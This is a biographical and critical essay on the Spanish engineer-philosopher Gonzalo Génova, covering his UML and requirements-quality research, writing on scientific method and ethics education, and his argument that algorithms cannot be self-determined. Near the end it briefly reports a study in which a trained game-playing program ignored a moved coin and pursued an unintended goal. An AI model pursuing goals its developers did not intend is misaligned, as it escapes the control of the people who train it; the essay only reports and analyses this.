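# Gonzalo Génova: software engineer and philosopher at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid

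## Education, university career and research on software models and requirements

Gonzalo Génova Fuster is a Spanish engineer and philosopher who works in the computer science department of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M). His early research was on the diagrams and written specifications from which programmers build software. He has since written on scientific method, the teaching of ethics to engineers, free will and machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave ethically. His writing on machine ethics is of interest partly because he has worked on an AI system himself, a program that he and three colleagues trained in 2020 to reproduce the verdicts of human experts. In 2022 he and two co-authors published the article "A Lesson from AI: Ethics Is Not an Imitation Game".

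*Ethics for Engineers*, a course by Génova and González for engineering students, gives the main dates of Génova's career. He qualified as a telecommunications engineer in 1992, took a bachelor's degree in philosophy in 1996, joined the UC3M department in 1999 and received a doctorate in computer engineering in 2003. He spent the academic year 2013–14 in Santiago de Chile, doing research and teaching at the University of Santiago, the Pontifical Catholic University and Andrés Bello University. His UC3M staff page, *Gonzalo Génova*, lists him as an associate professor in the field of model-driven engineering, in which developers first draw models of a program and then derive much of the code from them.

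Génova's philosophy degree came before his software research. An online bibliography, *Gonzalo Génova*, begins in 2001 with a paper on a detail of diagram notation, and nearly all its entries for the next few years concern such diagrams. It also lists two papers on the ethical responsibility of software engineers, from 2006 and 2007, so his interests in software and ethics overlapped in time.

### Models and the doctoral thesis

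Software engineering is the discipline of building programs too large for one person to keep in mind, and much of the work happens before anyone writes code. A team first has to find out what the client wants and write it down as requirements. Each requirement describes something the system must do or a condition it must meet, such as "The lift must stop at every floor where someone has pressed the call button." The team may also draw models, which are simplified representations of the system or of the part of the world it deals with. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard set of diagrams for such models.

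The class diagram, among the most familiar of these, consists of boxes and lines. A box stands for a class, a kind of thing such as Company or Person. The individual members of a class are called objects. A line between two boxes is an association, which means that objects of one class can be connected to objects of the other.

In his doctoral thesis, *Entrelazamiento de los aspectos estático y dinámico en las asociaciones UML* ("The intertwining of the static and dynamic aspects in UML associations"), Génova Fuster (2003) examined what sort of connection the line representing a UML association stands for. Juan Llorens Morillo supervised the thesis, and Génova defended it at UC3M on 9 July 2003. Much of the work had matured while he was a guest of the computer scientist Perdita Stevens at the University of Edinburgh from February to April 2002.

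The UML standard defined an association as a "semantic relationship" between classes, which Génova thought obscure, and practitioners had read it in two ways. On the static reading, an association records a fact, such as that a company has hired a person. On the dynamic reading, it is a channel through which objects in a program send one another messages. A message usually triggers an operation that the receiving object can perform, and an object with no connections to others could not interact with anything. James Rumbaugh, whose earlier modelling method was one of the main sources of UML, wanted associations to be as important as classes. Critics such as Brian Henderson-Sellers replied that UML relied too heavily on modelling data. They said its two-way associations broke the principle that a class should hide its inner workings, and that this made classes harder to reuse.

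The thesis illustrates the confusion with a small diagram in which a line labelled "hires" joins the classes Company and Person, and Person also contains an operation called "hire". The same verb names both a connection and an action. Génova proposed naming the line after a fact ("has hired") and keeping the verb of action for the operation. The thesis's main conclusion is that every association has both aspects. By recording part of the system's state, a line also determines how the system can behave.

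Génova also proposed that associations should join interfaces instead of whole classes. An interface is roughly the list of operations that a class offers to other code, so each side would depend on less of the other. This partly addresses the critics' objections. He then tested his answers with a tool that generated code from associations, and compared the results with code from two existing products, Rational Rose and MEGA.

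The epigraph of this engineering thesis comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. It describes the world as the totality of facts and facts as combinations of objects, which is very close to what Génova says about lines and boxes on the static reading. Two years later, in *A Semiotic Approach to UML models*, Génova, Valiente and Nubiola (2005) applied semiotics, the general theory of signs, to the same diagrams.

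### Analysis, design and generalization

Textbooks usually divide modelling into analysis, which describes the problem, and design, which describes a solution. In the lecture slides *Software Design Overview*, Llorens gives an example where the boundary is unclear. The requirement is that cars travel in a straight line from a hilltop to a hollow at 65 miles per hour and arrive within three minutes. Cars, a road and the formula relating distance to speed belong to analysis, while cables and pylons belong to the architecture of the solution. One could regard the bridge either as part of understanding the problem or as a first decision about how to solve it.

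Génova, Valiente and Marrero (2009), in *On the Difference between Analysis and Design, and Why it is Relevant*, argue that "analysis model" and "design model" are confused terms and that the confusion sometimes leads to bad engineering. They replace the single division with three separate ones, based on the reality a model represents, its purpose, and its level of abstraction, meaning how much detail it leaves out. Every model then has a position in a three-dimensional space, and turning one model into another is a move within that space.

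An example (an illustration, not one from the paper) may help. Take this diagram:

    Company  0..1 ——— has hired ——— *  Person

The symbols at the ends are multiplicities. "0..1" means that each person is connected to at most one company, and the asterisk means that a company may have hired any number of people. The diagram is false as a description of the world, because plenty of people have two jobs, but it may be correct as a description of software that stores one employer per person, perhaps because a tax office only asks for the main one. The diagram doesn't indicate which of the two it describes. A programmer who mistakes a description of the software for a description of the world will "correct" something that was right, and one who makes the opposite mistake will build a false belief about employment into the program.

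Models also differ in purpose. The same software diagram could document an existing program or give instructions for one that nobody has written yet. If the diagram and the program disagree, the diagram is wrong in the first case and the program is wrong in the second. The paper's evidence that such confusions do harm is its authors' own experience with practitioners, so the paper's value depends on whether the three distinctions help people read models, as they do in this small example.

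*Metamodeling generalization and other directed relationships in UML*, a 2014 article in UC3M's publication list, deals with how one-way relationships fit into the UML metamodel. The metamodel is a model of the language itself, with one box for "class", another for "association" and so on. Generalization is a one-way relationship that joins a specific class to a more general one, such as Employee to Person, since every employee is a person but not every person is an employee. In 2011, Génova, Llorens Morillo and colleagues had compared the UML metamodel with ISO 2788, a standard for thesauri, in which librarians arrange terms from broader to narrower, in *Las jerarquías conceptuales en UML*.

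### Measuring the quality of a requirement

Most requirements are written in ordinary prose because diagrams are of limited use to clients who cannot read them. However, a vague requirement can lead a team to build the wrong thing. Génova, Fuentes and colleagues (2011) proposed a way to measure this problem in *A framework to measure and improve the quality of textual requirements*, which appeared in a 2013 volume of *Requirements Engineering*. Four of the five authors, Génova, Llorens, Omar Hurtado and Valentín Moreno, belonged to UC3M's Knowledge Reuse Group. The fifth, José Miguel Fuentes, worked for The Reuse Company in Leganés. That company supplies the Requirements Quality Analyzer (RQA), which later work in the series used to compute the measures, so it had a commercial interest in the research's success.

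The framework starts from the qualities a requirement should have. The most important are that it matches what the client wants, that someone can check the finished system against it, and that engineers can change it easily. These depend on others, such as completeness and lack of ambiguity, which in turn depend on precision and on atomicity, meaning that the requirement expresses a single need. A program cannot measure any of these qualities directly, but it can count features of the text that tend to go with them, such as words, connectives, pronouns, vague expressions and terms from the project's agreed vocabulary.

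The simplest way to turn each count into a quality rating is to set thresholds. In *Application of machine learning techniques to the flexible assessment and improvement*, Moreno, Génova and colleagues (2020) give an example that counts "domain terms", the words from the agreed vocabulary. A requirement with no domain terms is bad, one with one to four is good, and one with more than four is dubious.

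The following sentence, counts and comments illustrate how the method would treat a vague requirement: "The system should usually show the results quickly, and it should be easy to use."

| Feature | Count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 | Short enough to cause no concern |
| Vague expressions | 3 ("usually", "quickly", "easy") | Readers will expect different things, and a tester has nothing to check |
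| Connectives | 1 ("and") | Two needs may be hiding in one sentence |
| Pronouns | 1 ("it") | Could mean the system or something else |
| Imperatives such as "must" | 0 | It is unclear whether this is an obligation or a wish |

Suppose that the threshold for vague expressions is "none: good; one: dubious; two or more: bad". The sentence fails, and the program can identify the three words responsible. An engineer might then split the sentence and write the first half as "The search screen must show the results of a query within two seconds." The program would flag nothing in this version, but it would also flag nothing if the limit were two hours. Counting words cannot determine whether two seconds is what the client needs.

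Génova and colleagues wanted the result to serve as advice. They warned that if managers use the numbers only to grade people, engineers will see a policeman instead of a counsellor and will resist. They therefore insisted on naming concrete defects and suggesting repairs, which should also teach engineers to write better.

Sánchez Holguín, Hurtado Jara and Génova Fuster (2016), in *Modelo para medir la calidad de activos de Ingeniería de Requisitos*, extended the earlier work to reusable patterns of requirements and explained how to combine many counts into one judgement. A count can relate to a quality in four ways: more is better, more is worse, a middling value is best, or a middling value is worst. Each count also has a weight for each quality. In their example for ambiguity, spelling and grammar mistakes have a weight of 4, punctuation has 3 and imprecise terms have 2.

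It is hard to see why a misspelling should make a text more ambiguous than a word like "adequate" does. The figures are only an example, and the paper says that an engineer's judgement is always necessary at the end. But someone has to choose such weights, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

### Learning the verdicts of experts

In 2020, Moreno and colleagues argued that fixed weights and thresholds are arbitrary and also rigid, since a good requirement for a medical device may look different from a good one for a news website. They proposed using machine learning to combine the counts instead. In the method they used, people supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The rule can then classify cases that nobody has judged.

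The examples were 1,035 requirements from the aerospace industry. Experts from a working group of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, had judged 545 of them good and 490 bad. The RQA program turned each text into 18 numbers of the kind described above, and the learning algorithms received only these numbers and the experts' judgments. One algorithm, C4.5, produces a decision tree, a branching series of conditions that ends in "good" or "bad". Another, PART, produces an ordered list of if–then rules. The researchers also ran each of them in two enhanced versions, which train many classifiers and combine their votes. To test all six, they divided the requirements into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

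The single decision tree agreed with the experts on 82.5% of the requirements, the single list of rules on 85.3%, and the best of the voting versions on 87.3%. The two classes were nearly equal in size, so a program that always answered "good" would have scored only about 53%. The best version still disagreed with the experts on about 130 of the 1,035 requirements. Some of these mismatches may come from disagreement among the experts themselves. Moreno and colleagues mention disagreement of 10–20% among experts on the quality of photographic images, but they give no figure for the aerospace requirements.

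They claim, with less support, that the results show learned rules fitting expert judgement better than the traditional weighted average. They did not run a weighted average on the data; all six methods were trees or lists of rules. They also stress that engineers can read and edit the rules. That is true of a single tree, even one with 71 end points, but much less so of a vote among many trees, which gave the best scores.

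The first branch of the tree runs against the standard advice that a requirement should state a need and leave the solution open, which makes design words a defect. The branch classifies a requirement as bad if it contains *no* design words and no verbs from the agreed vocabulary, and it was wrong about only four of the 166 requirements it covered. Moreno and colleagues allow that requirements written for software developers may tolerate terms closer to the solution than those written for clients, which may explain the rule. The pattern could also be peculiar to this collection. In either case, the program found features that correlated with the experts' approval, which are not necessarily the reasons for it.

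This matters for the second half of the paper, which turns the classifier into an adviser. Given a bad requirement, an algorithm looks for the cheapest change in its numbers that would satisfy one of the rules for "good". Let *M* be the present value of a feature and *M′* its value after the change. Each feature that changes adds a cost of

*F* + *K* · |*M* − *M′*|

where *F* is a fixed cost for touching that feature at all and *K* is the cost of each unit of change. The algorithm adds up these costs and lists the possible changes from cheapest to dearest.

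Their worked example is a requirement that an interface component must "typically" handle at least one "fast" connection with a service component, and another with a database component. It has one domain concept, and the nearest rule requires more than three, so the advice is to add three, at a cost of *F* + 3*K*. An engineer can add them by replacing "component" with "module" throughout, because "interface module", "service module" and "data base module" are the approved terms. The requirement then passes, even though it still contains "typically" and "fast".

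Moreno and colleagues take this to mean that the experts regarded missing vocabulary as a severe defect and vague words as a tolerable one. The data support only the weaker claim that, in this part of the tree, vocabulary separated good requirements from bad ones better than vagueness did. A requirement that says "fast" still doesn't give a tester a speed to check.

They recognized the danger that an engineer could respond to such advice by adding or deleting words until the program accepts the sentence, even if it becomes nonsense. They call someone who works this way a "bureaucrat engineer". They answer that the program offers a list of suggestions to responsible professionals, much as a word processor does when it marks a long sentence. They did not fully evaluate the adviser, so this study does not show how often its suggestions improve a requirement and how often they merely raise its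 score.

The next paper in the series, *An automatic methodology for the quality enhancement of requirements using genetic algorithms* (2021), by Daniel Adanza Dopazo, Moreno and Génova, also dealt with improving requirements. It is listed in Consorcio Madroño's *Genova Fuster, Gonzalo*, an entry in a research portal for Madrid universities. The paper used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and, over many rounds, combines them, randomly alters them and retains those that score best. The 2020 study had instead looked for the route to a rule in a decision tree that took the least effort. A genetic algorithm depends on its scoring function, so the method raises the question of whether a better score means a better requirement.

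This research was also collaborative. Génova was the corresponding author of both the original framework and the 2020 study. Moreno was one of the framework's five authors, the first author in 2020 and the second in 2021. Eugenio Parra, the third author in 2020, had already led a 2015 paper on classifying requirements with machine learning, written with Llorens, Moreno, Anabel Fraga and Christos Dimou but without Génova. Fraga, the fourth author in 2020, also worked with Moreno and Génova on programs that recognise UML diagrams among images on the web. Génova's collaboration with Moreno and Parra later extended beyond engineering. In 2022 the three published a paper on whether a mind can be transferred to a computer, and Moreno also co-wrote work on machine ethics with Génova.

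## Teaching ethics to engineers and questioning how computer science is done

In July 2010, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a three-page opinion article by Génova on how computer scientists judge one another's work. *Is Computer Science Truly Scientific?* (Génova, 2010) starts from an experience many academics share, having a paper rejected because it lacks empirical evidence. He thought this demand for evidence was far too narrow. He accepted experiments as legitimate but wanted room for research that is "more speculative than experimental in character", particularly in a field that descends from mathematics as well as physics.

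Génova argues that somebody has to formulate a theory, develop it and show that it would explain something before anyone can justify spending money on experiments. Experiments can also help determine whether a theory is true, but not whether it matters. To take an invented example, a careful trial might establish that programmers who indent with tabs finish eight seconds sooner, but there would still be little reason to publish it. *Is Computer Science Truly Scientific?* argues that research is scientific because it is public, meaning that other researchers must be able to follow the same path to the result. A proof can meet that standard as well as an experiment can. Génova pointed to people such as Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Edsger Dijkstra, whose reputations don't rest on experiments.

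He set out the philosophy behind this at more length in a 2011 conference paper with María del Rosario González Martín, a philosopher of education at Universidad Complutense de Madrid. They argue in *Cuatro problemas de método científico-experimental* ("Four problems of the experimental scientific method") that no procedure, however strict, can contain the whole of science.

One of their examples is the cock that crows at sunrise. Generalizing from past mornings gives the rule that it crows every day at dawn. This rule predicts tomorrow's crowing but doesn't explain it. To explain it, someone has to propose a cause, such as the growing light waking the bird. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, the subject of a book Génova published in 1997, called this step abduction, reasoning backwards from a fact to something that would account for it. The scientist then deduces what else should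 happen if the proposal is right and checks whether it does. Karl Popper left the origin of hypotheses to psychology and history, whereas Peirce held that abduction, though it often goes wrong, is still reasoning, which people can do well or badly.

The example also shows why the last step matters. In 2013 the biologists Tsuyoshi Shimmura and Takashi Yoshimura reported that cocks in constant dim light keep crowing at about the usual hour because an internal clock drives them. It was reasonable to explain the crowing by the growing light, but it took an experiment to show that this explanation was incomplete.

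Another of the four problems is induction, the step from observed cases to a general law. David Hume argued in 1748 that nobody can justify this step, because deduction doesn't support it and pointing out that it has worked so far is itself an induction. Scientists rely on it all the same, and no rule fixes in advance how many tests a theory should pass. Génova and González say it should pass as many as the scientific community can reasonably ask for. Deciding this, like choosing a method, means reasoning about methods from outside them, which they call "meta-methodical" reasoning.

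They also argue briefly against radical empiricism, the thesis that work is scientific only if empirical evidence supports it. No empirical evidence supports that thesis, so it is unscientific by its own standard. The argument works against radical empiricism, but an editor who asks for data needs only the narrower view that claims about what helps programmers should come with evidence from programmers.

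### Replies from empirical researchers

Joseph G. Davis of Sydney made a related complaint in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, accusing Génova of setting up a straw man. Davis described speculation as an early phase in which researchers pursue many ideas, only a few of which become theories, often backed by robust analytical models. He thought editors were unlikely to reject such theories out of hand, because they supply the hypotheses that experiments test, but he gave no figures to support this.

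Génova replied that by "speculative thinking" he had meant such theoretical contributions, so the two of them fundamentally agreed. He still differed on one point, arguing that theories about physical phenomena need empirical validation but theories about mathematical objects do not, and that many areas of computer science deal with conceptual objects closer to the mathematical kind.

The dispute is then about which parts of computing resemble mathematics. One can prove that an algorithm always finishes without running an experiment, but whether a style of diagram misleads its readers is a question about people. Software engineering, Génova's own field, has many such questions. His 2009 paper on analysis and design involves both kinds of question. Its three distinctions are conceptual, but a study of working engineers could test its claim that confusing them leads to bad engineering.

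For this reason, software researcher Dirk Riehle's response is harder to answer than Davis's. In *A Broader Notion of Computer Science*, Riehle (2010) agreed that the focus on empirical validation was too narrow, but saw it as progress because software engineering researchers' earlier treatment of human subjects had been "cursory at best". He also thought that forming a theory can be as rigorous as testing one, and recommended grounded theory, a social science method for building theories from data. This method leaves room for theorists but requires them to start with observations, which Génova had not required.

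### Counting publications

Rejection letters hurt more where careers depend on how many papers a researcher publishes. Génova criticized that system in a 2021 article for the website Rebelión, written with Anabel Fraga, his colleague at UC3M, and Hernán Astudillo of Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María in Chile. The article describes a disease of academic science in which the number of publications rises enormously without a matching advance in knowledge. Researchers slice their findings as thin as salami and send the slices to different journals.

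Five years earlier, the same three had made the case to other academics in *The scientometric bubble considered harmful* (Génova, Astudillo and Fraga, 2016), which calls for judging research on its own merits instead of by the journal in which it appears. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, drawn up by a group of journal editors and publishers in 2012, makes the same demand. Scientometrics is the measurement of research by counting things such as papers and citations. Its best-known product is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive. This average is a poor guide to a single paper. If one paper receives 91 citations and nine others receive one each, the average is ten.

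Génova and colleagues mainly address funding agencies and universities, especially in developing countries, and established scientists who sit on grant and hiring committees. This is sensible, because a young researcher who refuses to split a result across several papers just ends up with a shorter publication list. But under their proposal, a committee with two hundred applications would need time to read the work, and numbers, for all their faults, give some protection against favouritism.

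A three-page letter followed in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2019. Its thesis is its title, which UC3M lists as "The problem is not professional publishing, but the publish-or-perish culture". "Publish or perish" means that academics must keep producing papers to keep their jobs.

As with the scores for requirements, people can raise a number without improving what it is meant to measure. Génova still used numbers in his own engineering work, but he wanted them to serve as advice rather than grades.

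### The course "Ethics for Engineers"

González, his co-author on scientific method, completed her first degree in 1996 and her doctorate in philosophy and educational sciences in 2004. She has also taught philosophy of education at the University of Santiago de Chile. Génova and González describe her approach as phenomenological (it starts from lived experience) and personalist (it puts the person at the centre of ethics). Universidad Complutense de Madrid lists eleven publications she wrote with Génova.

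An early paper, written with Fraga and published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2007, dealt with responsibility for complex software. Agencia SINC reported its argument in *Científicos reclaman una educación ética en la ingeniería informática* (2008). Consequentialists judge an action by its results, while deontologists hold that an action can be right or wrong in itself. Génova complained that each side caricatures the other, as fanatics or as people without scruples. He and his co-authors defend a "moderate deontologism" that takes consequences seriously but recognizes some barriers that nobody may cross, because respect for human dignity depends on them.

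Suppose a hospital wants a program to rank patients for treatment. A moderate deontologist would compare how many patients each design helps, but would refuse a design that works by deceiving some of them, however many it helped. It is hard to know where the barriers are, since people who agree about dignity still disagree about, say, how closely an employer may monitor staff.

González told Agencia SINC that teachers of professional ethics meet two prejudices among computing students, who think that ethics is all a matter of opinion and that professional ethics consists of prohibitions. She and her co-authors see ethics as a creative search for new ways of doing good. UC3M was then about to teach professional ethics across the subjects of its new computing degrees. Génova welcomed this but also wanted a separate course.

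Génova and González say that the course "Ethics for Engineers: between survival and dignity" deals less with the profession's code of duties than with ethics in terms that suit an engineer's mentality. They describe this mentality as the belief that reality is what one can touch and measure, that mathematical deduction is the model of rational thinking, and that standard procedures give the best results. Students who think this way have trouble seeing the value of ethical thought, so the course addresses this difficulty from the start.

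The paper on scientific method contains material for answering each of these habits. Engineers depend on mathematics, though they cannot touch it. Proposing a hypothesis is rational but is not deduction, and no standard procedure can choose the right procedure. These replies can persuade engineers that they already rely on judgements they cannot measure. They do not show that any moral judgement is correct, and a student who thinks ethics is all opinion could accept them all.

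In *Teaching Ethics to Engineers*, Génova and González (2016) report on four runs of the course at three universities in Spain and Chile. They wanted students to reflect philosophically on their profession, starting from how they already think as engineers, and found that the course had a Socratic structure. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions people about their beliefs until they notice that these conflict. In the *Gorgias*, which the paper quotes, he says he is as glad to lose such an argument as to win one. A teacher might, for example, ask a student who believes only in what can be measured how to measure the truth of that belief.

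The results consist of student opinion surveys and the two teachers' assessment of what the course achieved. The course was taught in two countries, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one unusual class. But the surveys only measure what students thought of the course, and the teachers were judging a course they had designed themselves. Finding out whether students reason better about ethical problems afterwards would require testing them before and after, preferably alongside others who had not taken the course. It would be harder still to establish whether this or any ethics course changes how students behave at work ten years later.

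The course won an Expanded Reason Award, which Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Madrid and a Vatican foundation jointly give for work that brings the sciences into dialogue with philosophy and theology. Génova and González were among the winners of the second edition (Expanded Reason Awards, 2019). According to the notice for Génova's seminar *Ethics for machines* (2019), the award was given in 2018 in the teaching category. They kept developing their materials, and *Cuentos robóticos como recurso didáctico para enseñar ética a ingenieros informáticos* (Génova Fuster and González Martín, 2022) describes using a short science fiction story, "Robotic Dilemmas", to get students asking what moral conscience is.

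### Education beyond given goals

*Educational Encounters of the Third Kind* (Génova and González, 2017) gives a more general account of what an engineering school is for. It divides education into instruction, training and mentoring. Instruction teaches students to follow established rules, such as how to name the variables in a program. Training gives them a problem and teaches them to judge which of several solutions is best. Mentoring encourages them to decide for themselves which problems deserve solving. The paper compares these stages to following recipes, educating one's taste and inventing new dishes. It calls an engineer who never goes beyond following rules a "bureaucrat engineer", a phrase that reappears in the 2020 paper on requirements.

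Génova and González tried this in a software engineering course. They asked students to propose a problem instead of giving them one. Each problem had to arise from the everyday needs of ordinary people and be small enough for a semester. They picked the best proposals and let the rest of the class choose among them. The winners included a system for finding a parking space, a street game to promote tourism and an obstacle detector for people with impaired vision.

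They contrast this with the guidelines of ABET, an American body that accredits engineering and computing degrees. ABET listed nine outcomes that computing students should reach by graduation. Génova and González read three of them as assuming that somebody else supplies the problem, need or goal. None of the nine explicitly mentions self-determination, the capacity to set one's own goals. They propose adding the maturity to choose goals "in a creative, self-determined and responsible way, for the benefit of society".

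Their reading of ABET is somewhat severe. One of the three outcomes is the ability to analyse a problem and define the requirements for solving it, and they write in the same paper that a good requirements engineer discovers needs the client has not stated. They also admit that teachers can hardly assess the third stage, since there is no given goal to measure a student against. Yet they chose the winning proposals for originality, practicality and fit with the course, and gave the winners credit in their final marks. So teachers can apparently judge some of this without a precise measure, much as the paper says they judge the quality of a design.

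A more serious difficulty is that people can freely and creatively choose bad goals. An engineer who invents an addictive gambling game has identified a problem nobody assigned and solved it ingeniously. The words "responsible" and "for the benefit of society" exclude this case, but they come from ethics, not from self-determination. Génova and González accept that engineers should consider their clients and employers, and they value independent judgement partly as a defence against doing whatever a client wants. Independent judgement can protect against this only if engineers have also learned to tell good ends from bad ones, which the ethics course is meant to teach.

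The paper ends by comparing education with robotics. Instruction resembles programming a robot, and training resembles letting it learn how to reach the goals it was given. A robot that proposed its own goals would no longer fit the idea of an obedient robot.

### Explainability and the engineer's responsibility

In 2023 Génova wrote about the responsibility of engineers who build AI systems, in a five-page article for the Spanish philosophy journal *El Basilisco*. UC3M lists it as "Inteligencia artificial: explicabilidad, racionalidad y responsabilidad profesional del ingeniero" ("Artificial intelligence: explainability, rationality and the engineer's professional responsibility"). Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular answer. It bears on responsibility because engineers have to answer for the results of systems they put into use, even though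 nobody may be able to explain those results.

The 2020 requirements classifier is a small example of the problem, because the versions that agreed best with the experts are also the hardest to understand. A company choosing among them would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a version that is easier to understand.

Even with a readable version, an engineer must judge whether the program's grounds justify rejecting a requirement. Fraga had addressed this responsibility in 2008, when she told Agencia SINC that a program's complexity is no excuse for ignoring its consequences.

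## Work with Ignacio Quintanilla Navarro on algorithms and free will

When he and González compared education with robotics in 2017, Génova was already working with Ignacio Quintanilla Navarro on whether a machine could set its own goals. Quintanilla is a philosopher and psychologist in the department of educational studies at Universidad Complutense de Madrid. He wrote his 1992 doctoral thesis on George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that matter exists independently of minds (Universidad Complutense de Madrid, *Ignacio Luciano Quintanilla Navarro*). The university's *Publications in collaboration with researchers from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid* lists three works by Quintanilla and Génova: an article on whether human beings are robots, a companion article on the purpose of machines, and a paper for a Spanish AI conference in Granada in October 2018.

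Génova had approached the subject in two earlier essays. In *Turing and the Face of the Universe* (2015), he argued that the experimental method cannot reach God, moving from human evolution and Galileo to Alan Turing and the film *Blade Runner*. He then contributed an essay on computational machines and artificial consciousness to *Debate sobre la inteligibilidad de la conciencia* (2016), a journal issue about a book by the philosopher Juan Arana. He traced this essay to teaching ethics to engineering students, who know what a machine is, so he could explain freedom to them by contrast. When they told him that ethics is only social conditioning, he could ask who among them had never rebelled against their parents.

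The 2016 essay compares two robots from films. David, the robot child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, looks for a mother's love because others programmed him to need it. Génova saw no strong objection to a machine that behaved like this. Roy Batty, the artificial man in *Blade Runner*, asks why he exists and refuses to do what his maker wants. Génova thought that such a being could not be a programmed robot, whatever its body was made of.

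### The argument about Humean robots

*Are human beings humean robots?* (2018) turns this contrast into a proof. It starts from David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. By "passions" he meant wants and impulses more than emotions. In this view, passions pull on a person as forces pull on a body, and a passion can be overcome only by a stronger one. People use reason to work out how to satisfy their passions, but reason does not determine what those passions are.

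Génova and Quintanilla Navarro (2022), in *São os seres humanos robôs humeanos?*, a Portuguese translation of the paper, give the example of someone who wants to steal something and is afraid of arrest. They suggest that one could combine such conflicting passions into a single goal, perhaps as a weighted average. To put this in symbols, let *s*₁(*a*) be how far an action *a* satisfies the first passion, and *w*₁ the strength of that passion. The person then does whatever maximizes

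*w*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*a*) + …

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro use the term "Humean robot" for a being whose reason calculates which action is best but doesn't set the weights used in the calculation. Once reason has found the best action, the will has nothing left to decide and only starts that action.

They then argue that every computer is one. Génova defines an algorithm as a rule-based procedure that obtains a desired result in a finite number of steps, and "desired" is the important word for this argument. He and Quintanilla Navarro admit that computer scientists don't agree on a definition. They side with Robin Hill, whose 2015 definition says that an algorithm accomplishes a given purpose.

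Their example is a chess machine. A machine built to win may lose, but it cannot decide that it would rather lose. Another machine might play below its strength so that a beginner enjoys the game and learns from it. Its goal is different, but its designers chose that one too, and a machine cannot change the goal it was given.

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro argue that even a program that changes its goals follows a higher goal, which determines when it switches between lower ones. A delivery robot, for example, may abandon a parcel because its battery is low, but it cannot decide to stop selecting goals in this way.

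Génova and Quintanilla Navarro distinguish three ways behaviour might come about. In hetero-determination, stimuli and the way they are processed completely fix what a being does. A programmer supplies the processing in a computer, while in a person it would come from genes, upbringing and surroundings. In indetermination, chance also plays a part. A robot midway between two equally good charging points might pick one at random, which makes it harder to predict but no freer. In self-determination, the being directs itself. In a modest version, people can choose whether to pursue an end that comes from elsewhere. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro prefer a stronger version, in which people also choose their ends.

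Let A stand for algorithmic beings, whose behaviour an algorithm computes. Let H stand for Humean beings, whose behaviour obeys predetermined goals, and S for self-determined beings. The proof is then:

A ⇒ H      Every algorithmic being is Humean.
    S ⇒ ¬H     No self-determined being is Humean.
    ∴ S ⇒ ¬A   No self-determined being is algorithmic.

The first line implies that anything not Humean is not algorithmic (¬H ⇒ ¬A), and combining this with the second line gives the conclusion. The converse of the first line doesn't hold, because something might pursue fixed goals without computing anything in Turing's sense.

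Génova and Quintanilla Navarro conclude that if human beings are self-determined, they are not algorithmic machines. They do not claim to have shown that human beings are free. They also allow that someone might one day build a free artificial being, but they would not call it a robot or a computer, just as they think a washing machine that can decide to stop washing is no longer a washing machine.

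### What follows from the definitions

The inference is valid, and Génova and Quintanilla Navarro say that it follows from what they mean by "computational machine" and "freedom". This makes it hard to refute but of limited use for judging a particular device. Suppose a household robot stops cleaning one day and takes up painting, and nobody can trace the change to its makers' instructions. The proof doesn't rule this out, but the robot's owners would have to stop calling it a computational machine.

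The definition of an algorithm is also open to dispute. Turing's machines of 1936 follow a table of rules for what to write and where to move next, and the rules need not serve a purpose. If someone chose them by rolling dice, the machine would carry them out in the same way. Under Génova's definition, those rules would become an algorithm only when somebody wanted the result. But that would change nothing inside the machine, so it is hard to see how the machine could lose any freedom.

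The companion article, "Discovering the Principle of Finality in Computational Machines", is about purpose, or "finality". Génova later cited it for the claim that an algorithm's purpose comes from outside the algorithm. He had presented much of the reasoning in the 2016 essay and in a seminar in Pamplona. In *La abducción de la causa final* (2017), prepared for that seminar, he listed the article as under review.

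His main example is an unfamiliar device that someone finds in an attic. It moves in a cycle lasting 24 hours and one minute. It could be a clock that runs slow, or a device designed to have exactly this period, in which case it works perfectly. Its purpose might also have nothing to do with the cycle. Génova argues that no experiment can settle the question, and that the finder would have to ask the maker or read the manual. The purpose isn't a part of the device and exerts no force on its parts, but without knowing it, nobody can tell whether the device works. On this view, a mechanical system is a machine only if someone designed it for a purpose, so the solar system would be a machine only if someone, such as an alien civilization, had designed it for one.

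Génova is right that a list of movements doesn't include a purpose, and he accepts that engineers successfully guess the purposes of devices every day. But he overstates how hard it is to find a purpose. A dial with 24 evenly spaced marks would be good evidence for the slow clock. It would not be proof, but Génova and González had already pointed out that no number of observations proves a law of nature either.

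The example also creates a problem for the proof about freedom. If a machine's purpose lies in the intentions of its maker or user, that purpose need not restrict what the machine does. A couple might have a child so that someone will take over the farm, but the child might still become a dentist. The parents' purpose doesn't make the child a Humean robot. To show that every computer is a Humean robot, Génova and Quintanilla Navarro must also show that its purpose governs its behaviour. This is plausible for a chess program written to win, but less clear for a system that learns.

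### Goals that arise in training

Developers of learning systems usually choose a measure of success, and an algorithm then adjusts the system until it scores well. The system may end up pursuing something other than what they wanted. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, although nobody had chosen that as its goal.

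Whether this program had a predetermined purpose depends on what that phrase means. If it means what the developers wanted, the program did not follow it. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro could call this a failed computation, as they do when a computer's hardware doesn't follow its software, but the hardware here worked normally and the program pursued something quite consistently. If the phrase means any goal fixed by outside causes, the program had one, because its training produced it. This second meaning fits their account of hetero-determination and preserves the first line of the proof. But it also implies that any person whose goals come entirely from genes, upbringing and surroundings is a Humean robot. They can accept this because they never claimed to have shown that people are free.

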